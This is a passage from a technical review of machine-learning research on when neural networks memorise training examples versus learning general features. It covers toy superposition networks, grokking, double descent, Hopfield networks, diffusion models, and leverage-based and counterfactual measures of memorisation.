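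This suggests another possible rule. On average, each of the n features accounts for T/n of the total loss, which exceeds the value of a single example once T is larger than n. The original network had 10,000 features, so this rule also gives a threshold of 10,000 examples. A rule based on overlaps between examples can give the same number. The table shows what each rule would predict for three kinds of data, with the overlap rule scaled to match the others in the original experiment.

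| Rule for the switch | n = 10,000, S = 0.999 (original) | n = 1,000, S = 0.99 (Hobbhahn) | n = 10,000, S = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature occurs ten times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An average feature is worth one example | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Each example has 100 overlaps with the rest | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Hobbhahn's version can't distinguish between these rules, because he changed the number of features and their frequency together, keeping about ten features in each example. Jermyn mentions changing only the sparsity. If that was all he changed, the way his curves lined up favours counting occurrences over the other two rules.

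### What training finds and what fits best

Later work found that memorising gives a lower training loss than learning features up to about 500,000 examples. At a sparsity of 0.999, that crossover comes at 500 occurrences per feature, rather than the ten in the rule. So ten occurrences may be when the network learns the features in training, even though memorising is still the better solution.

The same discovery weakens the weight-decay test. If training stopped at poor solutions before reaching the limits of storage, the test could not show how those limits affect a well-trained network. Anthropic's note does not report whether the crossover at 500,000 examples moves with weight decay or sparsity, so the storage explanation could still hold for the best solution even if it is wrong for the original networks.

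Training does not always lag so far behind. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate new examples by removing noise step by step. Their artificial data fell into a few clusters, and each of the model's M adjustable components could settle on the centre of a cluster or on a single training example. They calculated the training loss of a model that stores M of the T training examples and compared it with the loss of one built from the true clusters. The first loss falls as M grows, and at some value of M the two are equal.

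Models trained by gradient descent switched from generalising to memorising at about that point, when they had roughly 0.8 components per training example. With 200 examples, that would be 160 components. The prediction was off by only one or two components on average, including in settings held back for testing. (Buchanan and colleagues did fit one ingredient to the observed switches, namely how much weight each level of noise gets in the loss.)

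There, comparing training losses was enough to predict what training would do. In the two-dimensional toy network, the same comparison was off by a factor of 25 to 100 in dataset size. This is probably because a component can move onto a training example by itself, while the toy network has to build up large weights and biases that cancel precisely across many examples at once.

### How many copies does it take?

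All the datasets so far contained each example once. Jermyn also tried datasets in which some examples appeared several times, as Henighan and colleagues had suggested. With two or three copies, the results looked the same as without repetition, but with more, the network represented the repeated example alongside ordinary features.

To estimate how many copies an example needs, Jermyn compared what the network gains by memorising it with what it gains by learning a feature:

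1. A feature occurs T(1 − S) times in the dataset. If each occurrence adds A to the loss, learning the feature perfectly removes A·T(1 − S).
2. An example contains n(1 − S) features on average. If it appears R times, memorising it perfectly removes R·A·n(1 − S).
3. Memorising removes more when R is greater than T/n.

The sparsity cancels because rarer features reduce the value of both options in the same proportion. This rough argument leaves out constant factors, so it predicts only that the required number of copies is proportional to T/n.

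Jermyn checked this with networks that had two hidden dimensions and one repeated example, using both the original data and the tenfold smaller kind. He counted the example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1% of all examples. For larger values of T/n, the boundary between memorised and not memorised followed the line

R = 0.4 T/n.

With 10,000 features and 200,000 examples, the line is at 8 copies. With 400,000 examples it is at 16.

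The constant of 0.4 is below the 1 that the rough argument, taken literally, would give. Jermyn's criterion may be part of the reason. In a dataset of 200,000, the top 0.1% contains 200 examples, so an example could meet the criterion before the network reconstructs it well.

The fitted line fails when T/n is small, and an example needs more than T/n copies to be memorised. Jermyn doesn't explain this, but chance differences in how often features occur probably contribute. A repeated example has to displace one of the five features that the network would otherwise learn, and a network that minimises its loss would learn features that happen to be unusually common. With 30,000 examples, the average feature occurs 30 times, but the fifth most common of 10,000 occurs about 50 times. At 0.1 per occurrence, the example would need about five copies to match that feature. T/n is only 3 here, and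 the fitted line gives 1.2. With 200,000 examples, the fifth most common feature is only about a quarter more frequent than average, so the effect is much smaller.

### Sharing the plane

Jermyn published a detailed run at exactly that size. The dataset had 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. In its two dimensions, the trained network represented four features and the repeated example, which took the place of the fifth feature it would normally have learned. So a network can memorise one example and represent features at the same time.

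When several examples were repeated, each one the network memorised replaced another feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network memorised five of them and represented none of the usual features.

The limit of five is odd, because networks trained on only ten examples stored all ten, arranged as a decagon. The decagon's biases would also suppress the response to nearly all of the other examples, which share few features with the ten. Storing ten repeated examples should therefore lower the training loss further than storing five. As with the switch to features, the limit may arise because training fails to find a better solution that the network could represent.

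Close to the threshold, Jermyn saw what he called "near misses", in which the repeated example gained a large share of a dimension during training and then lost it. Some of his networks without repeated examples also briefly learned features and then lost them. A snapshot taken partway through training can therefore give the wrong idea of what the finished network stores.

### Do memorised examples always displace features?

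Memorised examples and shared features can also coexist in a network with more capacity. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained to recover clean examples from noisy versions. The analysis assumes that the training data form well-separated clusters, some of which consist of a single example repeated many times.

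They proved that the training loss then has a local minimum (a solution that no small change improves) where the weight matrix has two kinds of columns. Some columns are scaled copies of the repeated examples. The others represent the main directions of variation in the remaining clusters, which the network needs for new examples. Zhang and colleagues also trained such a network on data with duplicates and found both kinds of columns.

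Their theorem includes a condition on the penalty for large weights. For an example x that appears R times among T, it works out as

R/T > λ/‖x‖²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖x‖² is the example's squared length. As R/T falls towards this limit, the column that stores the example shrinks to zero. If the example has length 1 and λ is 0.001, it must make up more than one thousandth of the dataset. As in Jermyn's rule, the number of copies matters only relative to the size of the dataset, but here the threshold comes from the penalty and not from competition with features.

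The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 2023 network because it requires the clusters to point in directions more than 90 degrees apart, which is impossible when no input has a negative entry. Zhang and colleagues report that similar conclusions hold more generally. The theorem also shows only that the mixed solution exists, not that training reaches it.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a classification problem in which memorising is part of the task. Most training examples have labels that follow a fixed rule, but a fraction ε are "facts" with random labels. Nothing in the data marks which examples are facts. A good learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts it was trained on.

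The learner can't distinguish the facts from label noise. A random label agrees with a two-way rule half the time, so if 20% of the examples are facts, about 10% of the labels contradict the rule. In the rules-and-facts model, a penalty on large weights can therefore help the learner apply the rule but make it memorise fewer of the facts. This drawback didn't appear in regression, where the penalty removed the peak in test error.

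The severity of this trade-off depends on the learner. Farné and colleagues studied models with fixed features, where spare parameters make it possible to memorise the facts, but only some choices of features allow both perfect recall and the best generalisation. On an image task based on CIFAR-10, deeper networks that learned their own features had a much weaker trade-off. The one-for-one exchange in Jermyn's pentagon therefore probably happens because the model has so little room, rather than because memorising always requires it.

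### A share of the dataset

The prediction that matters for larger models is that memorising depends on an example's share of the dataset, not only on its number of copies. Dividing Jermyn's fitted line by T gives R/T = 0.4/n, so with 10,000 features an example has to make up at least 1/25,000 of the dataset to be memorised. If the dataset grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the example needs ten times as many copies to have the same effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in language models, where the same number of copies led to less memorising in a larger training set.

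The exact proportion is unlikely to carry over to real text, because the number of features, n, is fixed in the toy data. A larger collection of text contains more rare people, places and phrases, so n grows with the dataset. T/n and the number of copies an example needs therefore both grow more slowly than T.

A wider network should also need fewer copies of an example to memorise it. The repeated example has to be worth more than the least valuable feature the network would otherwise keep, and a wider network has room for rarer features. If that least valuable feature occurs half as often, half as many copies are enough to displace it.

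## Do other small models make the same switch for the same reason?

The toy network stores training examples when the training set is small and features when it is large. Researchers have seen similar changes in networks that learn arithmetic, in image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, and in models that recall or generate patterns. To tell whether these are all the same change, we need to compare what each system stores before and after it, and what causes it.

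### Addition as rotation

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A small transformer trained on some of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers soon gets every training pair right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stays near chance. After much more training, its accuracy on those other pairs rises to 100%.

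Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that such a network ends up turning addition into rotation about a circle. It places each number a at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then uses trigonometric identities to compute the sine and cosine for a + b from those for a and b. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

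On a single circle with frequency k = 1, the wrong answers next to the right one score 0.9985, almost as high as the right answer. The polygon of stored examples has the same problem and needs large weights to separate neighbouring corners. The arithmetic network adds up scores from several circles with different frequencies. At k = 40, the same wrong answers score −0.61, so a few circles are enough to separate the candidates without huge weights.

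*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the formation of these circles in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights give some components a head start.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. The rotation algorithm then gradually forms alongside the memorised answers, and finally training removes them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump in test performance in this last phase, called cleanup, because noise from the memorised answers hides the general algorithm until then.

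So the jump is sudden only in the test results. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found the same in several tasks, including combining permutations. They projected the networks' last hidden vectors onto random subspaces and recorded the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means a better representation. The number fell throughout training. For test inputs, 5% to 50% of the drop came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the updates to the final layer, which turns hidden vectors into answers, favoured the training examples.

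### Why training removes correct answers

The memorised answers are all correct, so the training loss alone gives little reason to replace them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the switch to weight decay. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, its logit, and a larger logit for the right answer lowers the loss. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the general algorithm produces the same logits from smaller weights, relying more on it and less on memorisation reduces the penalty without making the fit worse. The switch comes late because the general algorithm develops more slowly than memorisation.

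The size of the dataset determines which solution needs the smaller weight norm (the overall size of the weights). Each new training pair is another item to memorise, but a general algorithm that already gets the pair right doesn't have to change. The norm needed for memorising should therefore grow with the dataset, while the norm for the general algorithm stays the same. At some critical dataset size the two norms are equal.

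To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough for the rotation algorithm to account for over 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of the same size, but the others did not. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, but the two trends were clear.

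The account also predicted two effects that nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has already learned the general algorithm should lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the data. In the experiments, test accuracy fell from near 100% to almost zero below a certain subset size. This size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted, because weight decay penalises both solutions at the same rate.
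- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end with a mixture of the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%.

These successful predictions make the account unusually well supported, but it is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but they did not test this.

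### The same cost in the polygon

The polygon's squared weights also grow roughly as the cube of the number of examples, while a pentagon of features needs the same weights for any dataset. The toy network fits the efficiency account in this respect.

Unlike in the toy network, both solutions in modular addition fit the training set perfectly, so the weight norm can decide between them. The pentagon removes less than 1% of the toy network's training loss. Weight decay has to outweigh the other solution's much better fit before it favours the pentagon, so the switch should depend on how strong the weight decay is. If a penalty proportional to the squared weights determined the largest polygon worth keeping, making the penalty ten times stronger would reduce the number of corners by a factor of about 2.2, the cube root of ten.

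Adam Jermyn found that changing the weight decay did not move the point at which the toy network switches. This counts against the efficiency account in the toy network, although the same result in modular addition would support it. The evidence is weak, because switch points in similar experiments differ by a factor of four, which makes a shift by a factor of two easy to miss.

### Attempts to join grokking and double descent

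Grokking and double descent each involve a late improvement on new data. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that the two are the same process. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern at different speeds. Simple heuristics come first and generalise well, memorised answers come next and generalise badly, and a slower pattern that generalises well eventually takes over. The probability that a pattern gets a training example right follows an S-shaped curve over time. Davies and colleagues could turn double descent into grokking by changing only how many examples the first and last patterns can ever get right.

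In division modulo 97, for example, they found that networks quickly learn the heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises test accuracy above chance. They also predicted that grokking would appear as networks get larger, not only as they train for longer, and confirmed this with transformers of different widths, each trained for 400,000 steps.

The three-pattern model describes the curves better than it explains them, because Davies and colleagues assume that the slow pattern wins in the end and choose the curves that produce each shape. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies one measurement to both grokking and double descent. It counts the parameters a network effectively uses on training inputs and on test inputs. In both cases, the two counts diverge when test error keeps improving after a perfect fit to the training data. Different mechanisms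 could produce this divergence, so it does not establish a common cause.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) predicted when double descent should appear by combining two trends in modular addition. Larger networks can memorise more examples, and they also have a lower critical dataset size, the number of examples needed to switch from memorising to the general algorithm. A small network cannot memorise its whole training set, so it partly generalises because that lowers the training loss. A medium-sized network can memorise everything, and with little data it does not go on to generalise. A larger one generalises again because its critical dataset size is lower.

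With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy first rose with the width of the network, then fell to zero at widths from 24 to 40, and then rose again. With 3,000 pairs it only dipped, and with 4,000 or more it rose steadily. On a harder task, (a+b)² modulo 113, accuracy also fell to zero with 3,000 pairs. No labels were wrong, so label noise did not cause this double descent.

The small and large networks generalise for different reasons. In the small ones, which Huang and colleagues describe as being in "progression", the weight norm rises as they start to generalise, whereas in grokking it falls. The toy network is more like progression, because two dimensions can't hold a large dataset, and when the dataset is large enough, learning features can reduce the training loss further than storing examples. For the best solutions, this happens at about 500,000 examples.

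Huang and colleagues also found that memorising can keep a network from learning a general solution. When they added thousands of random answers to the training set for modular addition, a network needed to be about 1,570 times as large to generalise on the addition task. The toy network similarly lost features to repeated examples, although the tasks and storage limits differ.

### How large must a network be before it groks?

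Huang and colleagues' account implies that a network with enough capacity to memorise its training set will do so before it generalises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on division modulo a prime p. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on half of all valid pairs, with ten runs for each combination of model size and prime.

They measured capacity with a method adapted from work on language models. They trained networks on random labels and measured how many bits the predictions saved compared with guessing every answer with equal probability. This gave a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or about 43,000 bits, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

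Networks slightly too small to store a list of answers still reached nearly perfect accuracy on both training and test pairs, so they must have found a more compact solution. Some larger networks could store the list but still generalised without delay. Grokking occurred in all ten runs only at still larger sizes, so the threshold for grokking does not depend on capacity alone.

Song and Ye instead compared how long a network takes to fit random answers containing as much information as the real training set with how long it takes to generalise on the real task. In small networks, generalising is faster, so there is no delay. As networks grow, both times fall, but the memorising time falls faster until the two are equal. Across ten primes, the sizes at which the times cross were in almost the same order as the observed thresholds, with a correlation of 0.988. However, grokking typically began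 at a size about 32% below the crossing, and this gap changed with the training settings.

The memorising time depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, it is about 37 epochs (passes through the data) when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A larger prime makes the dataset larger, which slows memorising. Extrapolating from primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently beyond p = 168. This was only approximately right, as they still found five cases at primes from 173 to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

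These results support Davies and colleagues' proposal that learning speeds matter, and they count against the idea that capacity sets the boundary where grokking begins. They do not show that grokking and double descent are the same process, because the experiment measured only the delay between fitting and generalising. The time to generalise is also not a clean measurement, because a network may be memorising at the same time.

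The efficiency account is about which solution a network ends up with, not which one appears first. Whether the network visibly memorises before it generalises depends on how long it takes to learn each solution.

### Grokking on ordinary images

*Omnigrok* (2022) used the size of the weights to explain grokking and extend it beyond arithmetic. A network that starts with very large weights memorises quickly, and regularisation then takes a long time to shrink the weights to a range where the network generalises. Test loss forms a single U shape when plotted against the weight norm. This is compatible with double descent because the size of a network doesn't determine the size of its weights.

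Chou and colleagues re-examined one such case, in which a network with starting weights more than four times their usual size learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 images. The network's representation became worse before test accuracy rose, whereas in the arithmetic tasks it improved throughout. Final accuracy was only about 80%. Neither the delay nor the worsening occurred under standard training, but that also used far more images, so the difference could be due to the weights, the data or both. Even so, delayed generalisation on images may not have the same cause as in arithmetic.

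### Where a classifier puts its wrong labels

An image classifier cannot fit a wrong label by finding a better general rule, so it has to treat that picture as an exception.

To examine how their three CIFAR-10 networks did this, Kubo and colleagues took each class, such as frogs, and averaged the hidden vectors of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures separately. They then measured the angle between the two averages. The two groups moved apart during training, most strongly in the layers near the output. In the two larger networks this began after about 1,000 epochs, just as they started to fit the wrong labels well. The smallest network separated the groups later and to a lesser degree.

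Separating the two groups is not enough to produce a second descent. The medium-sized network separated them about as well as the largest, but only the largest had a second descent. As that descent began, one neuron in the largest network's second hidden layer became far more active than the others. Its activity depended on what a picture showed, not on the picture's assigned label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this neuron helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to fit exceptions. But similar neurons eventually appeared in the two smaller networks, which had no second descent, and the evidence for the neuron's role is based on timing and correlation.

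In an earlier study, Gu and colleagues found that correctly and wrongly labelled pictures were close together in the last hidden layer of a fully connected network. Kubo and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to that network's much smaller size. Gu and colleagues also found more separation in larger image networks, which supports this explanation.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks of different widths in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They found each test picture's nearest neighbour in one representation, then checked how near that neighbour was to the picture in another. On their measure, a value near 0 means the first representation predicts the second, and a value near 1 means it does not.

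When two networks with the same architecture were trained from different starting weights, the mismatch between their hidden layers followed a double descent as width increased, much like the test error. In very wide networks the mismatch almost disappeared, and moderate label noise had little effect on the hidden layers. The noise had a large effect only on the ten scores just before the output, even in networks with four hidden layers.

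This need not contradict the separation that Kubo and colleagues saw in several hidden layers, because Umar and colleagues compared the arrangement of test pictures, while Kubo and colleagues compared averages over training pictures. A network can move its wrongly labelled training pictures away from the others while barely changing how it arranges new ones. The networks and training times also differed.

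The robustness of very wide networks may be weaker evidence about learning than it seems. Umar and colleagues found that when such networks were trained on correct labels, their hidden layers became nearly equivalent to layers with random weights. Two representations can therefore agree because both preserve most of the input, even if neither has learned better features. Training on completely random labels, however, produced representations that were worse than random features.

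Chou and colleagues also attribute much of the damage to the network's final layer. In their example of double descent during training, a new linear classifier fitted to the last hidden vectors recovered the correct labels better than that layer did. The representation also deteriorated while test performance was getting worse. As test performance recovered, the wrong labels increasingly drove the updates to the final layer. Neither the double descent nor these signs appeared when the labels were clean.

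This is different from grokking, where the representation slowly improves and training removes the memorised answers. The classifier keeps the wrong labels it memorised after the second descent, but its test performance recovers because those exceptions affect its predictions on new pictures less. This is closer to storing a mix of facts and rules than to switching from examples to features.

### A memory that discovers features

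A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory with N units, each set to +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. For each stored example, a fixed rule strengthens the connection between two units that agree and weakens it between two that differ. To recall an example, the network starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly adjusts each unit to its neighbours until the pattern stops changing. If the examples are independent random patterns, the network can recover up to about 0.14N of them before interference between them makes recall fail.

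In *Storage and Learning Phase Transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) instead built each example by randomly mixing the same hidden features and reducing the result to +1s and −1s. The network recovers the examples when there are few of them and can recover the features when there are enough, although it never received any feature on its own.

More data helps because each example shifts the connections slightly towards the features it contains. Over P examples, the shifts towards a given feature add up in proportion to P, while interference with random signs grows only as √P. Four times as many examples therefore double the feature's strength relative to the interference. An individual example contributes its own pattern only once, so that pattern gets no stronger as interference from the other examples grows.

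Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) found that with still more examples, these networks can also settle into new mixtures of the features, including examples they never stored. This is a stronger form of generalisation, because the network has patterns for inputs outside its training set.

The Hopfield network's weights are a sum over examples, with no weight decay or gradual training. Repeated features can therefore produce a switch without any pressure towards small weights. This makes the recurrence explanation more plausible for the toy network, but that network is also trained to reduce a loss, and storing examples may be a more efficient way to reduce it.

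### Diffusion models memorise last

A sufficiently flexible diffusion model can minimise its training loss by learning to turn noise back into its training examples, so we need to explain why trained models create anything new.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that training time partly explains why these models generalise. The models began to generate good new examples early in training and began to reproduce training examples only later. The size of the dataset hardly affected when good new examples appeared, but the training time before memorising began grew in proportion to it. A model that starts memorising after a certain number of steps with 1,000 examples should take about ten times as long with 10,000. Beyond a dataset size that depends on the model, it no longer memorises however long it trains.

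They found the same two times in a simplified model with fixed random features, where they could calculate the learning process. The parts of the solution that reflect the general distribution form quickly, and those that depend on the particular training examples form slowly. Linear regression has a similar difference in speed, because gradient descent learns a direction's weight at a rate proportional to v, how much the examples vary along it. It therefore learns the directions with the least variation last, and stopping early avoids much of the noise in them.

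Diffusion models generalise first and memorise later, because the general pattern is faster to learn but the memorised solution has a lower training loss. This is the reverse of grokking, in which an arithmetic network memorises first because that is faster, then generalises because the general solution needs smaller weights. Some of Jermyn's toy networks followed the same order as diffusion models when they briefly represented features and then lost them. Classifiers trained on noisy labels also learn the general pattern before the exceptions, although the largest then have a second descent.

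### A rising cost, with different consequences

| System and what changes | Stored before | Stored after | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, more examples | Examples | A few features | Recurring features; the role of weight size is unsettled |
| Modular arithmetic, longer training | Answers to training pairs | Rotation algorithm | Smaller weights for the same fit |
| Noisy classifier, longer training | General pattern | General pattern and exceptions | Pressure to fit wrong labels, then their separation |
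| Hopfield network, more examples | Examples | Features and their mixtures | Contributions from recurring features |
| Diffusion model, longer training | General pattern | Examples | Lower training loss, reached slowly |

In the arithmetic networks, the Hopfield network, the diffusion models and the toy network, memorising becomes harder as the dataset grows, while the general solution does not become harder in the same way. This is why more data tends to favour general solutions in all of them. Memorising more data requires larger weights in the polygon and in modular addition, takes longer training in Song and Ye's transformers and in diffusion models, and causes more interference in the Hopfield network.

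The evidence does not show a shared cause for the switch. Weight decay is a well-tested cause in modular addition, but the Hopfield network switches without it, and Jermyn's results do not suggest that it sets the scale at which the toy network switches. The Hopfield network is the closest match to the toy network in what it stores, because it moves from storing individual examples to storing the features that compose them. Among the arithmetic networks, the small one that cannot memorise everything is a closer match than the large one that groks.

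Grokking and double descent under label noise are similar mostly in their test curves. Both show a late improvement on new data, but the network that groks discards what it memorised, while the network trained on noisy labels keeps it. We therefore can't tell from a test curve alone whether a network has replaced its stored examples with features or has only stopped them from interfering with new inputs.

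## Can memorised examples be found inside a trained network?

Nobody has a list of the features that a large network represents, but whoever trained it has the training examples. If the network stores some of these examples along their own directions, as the toy network does, it should be possible to find them by running the whole training set through the network and checking which hidden vectors point in a direction that no others share.

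### From polygons to handwritten digits

Chris Olah looked for memorised examples inside a trained network in a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues. He used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

The dimensionality of an example, as used for the polygons, considers only the direction of the example's own hidden vector. That is too strict for a more realistic network. A memorised 7 probably also activates features that it shares with other sevens, so much of its hidden vector lies in crowded directions. Olah therefore defined the *maximal data dimensionality*, which takes whichever direction v gives the example the largest share:

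D*ᵢ = sup_v (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ(v·hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, the sum runs over all training examples, and "sup" means the highest value over all v.

Most digits had roughly the same score. A few scored almost 100 times as high as a typical digit, and these tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

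### A score that statisticians already use

The search over directions has an exact solution. It isn't in Olah's comment, but it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a·b)² ≤ (a·a)(b·b).

1. Write A for the matrix Σⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ, which records how far the hidden vectors together extend in each direction. The denominator of D* is then vᵀAv.
2. If A is invertible, let u = A^(1/2)v. The denominator becomes u·u, and the numerator becomes (u·A^(−1/2)hᵢ)².
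3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the numerator is at most (u·u)(hᵢᵀA⁻¹hᵢ), so the ratio is at most hᵢᵀA⁻¹hᵢ. The direction v = A⁻¹hᵢ reaches this value.

So D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀA⁻¹hᵢ. Statisticians call this quantity the *leverage* of an example, and it measures how strongly the example's label pulls a least-squares regression towards it.

The score never exceeds 1, because the denominator includes the example's own term. The scores across the training set add up to the number of independent active hidden units. With 512 such units and 60,000 digits, the average is about 0.0085. If Olah's typical digit was near this average, his outliers scored close to 0.85, so each had a direction along which hardly any other digit extended.

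Suppose nine examples have the hidden vector (1, 0) and a tenth has (0, 0.1). The nine score 1/9 each. The tenth has a hidden vector only a tenth as long, but it scores 1, the highest possible score, because no other example extends in that direction. Olah noted that the score is closely related to the likelihood of an example under a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted to the hidden vectors. If that Gaussian is centred at zero, the log-likelihood is a constant minus D*ᵢ times half the number of examples, so high-scoring examples are the ones with unusual hidden vectors.

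An unusual hidden vector is not by itself evidence that the network has memorised an example. The formula contains neither the example's label nor the network's output, so an example can score highly even if the network gets it wrong.

In the toy network, a high score does not reliably identify a memorised example. When the network stores thirty examples as a polygon, it has memorised all of them, yet each scores exactly the average, 2/30. When a network has instead learned a pentagon of features from 10,000 examples, only about 50 of those examples contain any of the five features, and the hidden vectors of the rest are close to zero. The 50 therefore share most of the total score of 2, at up to 0.04 each, or 200 times the average. The network handles these outliers with its generalising features.

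### The same ranking before any training

Marius Hobbhahn repeated the MNIST experiment with 50,000 of the digits and got a similar curve, with similar odd digits at the top. He then varied the network and its training:

- **Random seeds.** Networks trained from different starting weights ranked the digits in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.87 for every pair.
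- **Weight decay.** He expected stronger weight decay to make the network share more features and so even out the scores, but it changed almost nothing.
- **Errors.** The few training digits that the trained network got wrong were spread about evenly over the range of scores. In networks trained only briefly, errors were somewhat more common among the high scorers.
- **Training time.** The curve barely changed during training, and even an untrained network with random weights ranked the digits in nearly the same order.

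The last result is the most damaging because, as a reader of Hobbhahn's results pointed out, a shape already present before training can't be evidence of what the network learned. The same reader noticed that images of the digit 1 consistently had low scores, which suggests that the ranking reflects something about the images themselves. Ones look much alike, so few have unusual hidden vectors in any network.

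The leverage formula supports this reading, because multiplying all hidden vectors by the same invertible matrix leaves every score unchanged. Halving them all, for example, has no effect on the scores, which may be part of why weight decay made so little difference. Training can change the scores only by changing the hidden vectors in some other way. A layer of random weights keeps much of the information in an image, so an image that is unusual in its pixels tends to remain unusual in the hidden layer.

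Hobbhahn also warned that D* is tricky to compute by searching over directions, and that a search stopped too early gives a plausible curve with misleading details. An unfinished search can only give scores that are too low. This might explain why the low end of his curves varied so much between seeds, which he suspected came from a flaw in his code or in the measure. The formula needs no search, and inverting a 512-by-512 matrix takes a fraction of a second.

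Hobbhahn still became more convinced that D* measures something meaningful. He applied it to a small version of the double-descent experiment and, as he had predicted, found high, even scores for small datasets and lower, more uneven scores for large ones. The average falls automatically because the same total is divided among more examples. The growing unevenness reflects a change in the network, but in the pentagon it comes from the examples that contain learned features.

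Two controls would make the MNIST result more informative. The first compares each digit's score with its score in the untrained network, so that only the change counts. The second, proposed by a reader of the original paper, scores digits that were not in the training set. If odd-looking new digits score as highly as odd-looking training digits, the score does not measure memorisation.

### Training again without the example

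A direct test of whether a network memorised an example is to train it again without that example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the *counterfactual memorisation* of a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Accuracy here is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. A text that any good model could predict has a low score, because the models trained without it also predict it accurately.

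Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections. They needed many models because chance differences between training runs would hide the effect of a single text if they compared just two models, one trained with it and one without. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents. Every document was therefore in the training set of about 100 models and absent from about 300, so the researchers used the same 400 models to score every document.

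The texts with the highest scores were mostly unconventional, such as tables, passages in several languages and text in capital letters. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that were not. Reports of particular events often had intermediate scores. Stock-market notices generated from a template scored about 0.04, because models could learn nearly everything in them from other notices with the same template. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models trained on them could not learn them.

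So an unusual text is not always memorised. To be memorised, a text has to be unusual enough that other texts don't help the model learn it, but regular enough that the model can still learn it. D* doesn't show whether an unusual text is regular enough to learn.

Counterfactual memorisation can miss repeated text. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39). Removing one copy of a much-copied passage changes little, even though the model may recite the passage word for word. In Adam Jermyn's toy experiments, repetition made a network store an example among its features, so this test could miss the clearest cases of such storage.

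One could remove all the copies together. But a participant in the online discussion of the toy experiments observed that there is no natural point at which to stop removing related documents. Removing every document that contains a certain Bible verse tests whether the model memorised the verse, but one could go on to remove every document about frogs, including those that never use the word, which would test what the model can generalise about frogs.

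The test also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings from 96 models were fairly stable, but even 96 is far too many to train at the size of a modern language model. Their models were small and were trained for 60 passes over their data, many more than is usual in language modelling, so the amount of memorising they found doesn't carry over directly to modern language models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and proposes a measure for large models that takes less compute.

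### Memorising in the layers below

In least-squares regression, leaving out an example with leverage D multiplies the error on it by 1/(1 − D). The error would grow by less than 1% for a digit with a score of 0.0085, and almost sevenfold for one with a score of 0.85. D* is therefore a reasonable guide to how much the error on an example would grow if we refitted only the last layer without it and left the hidden vectors as they were.

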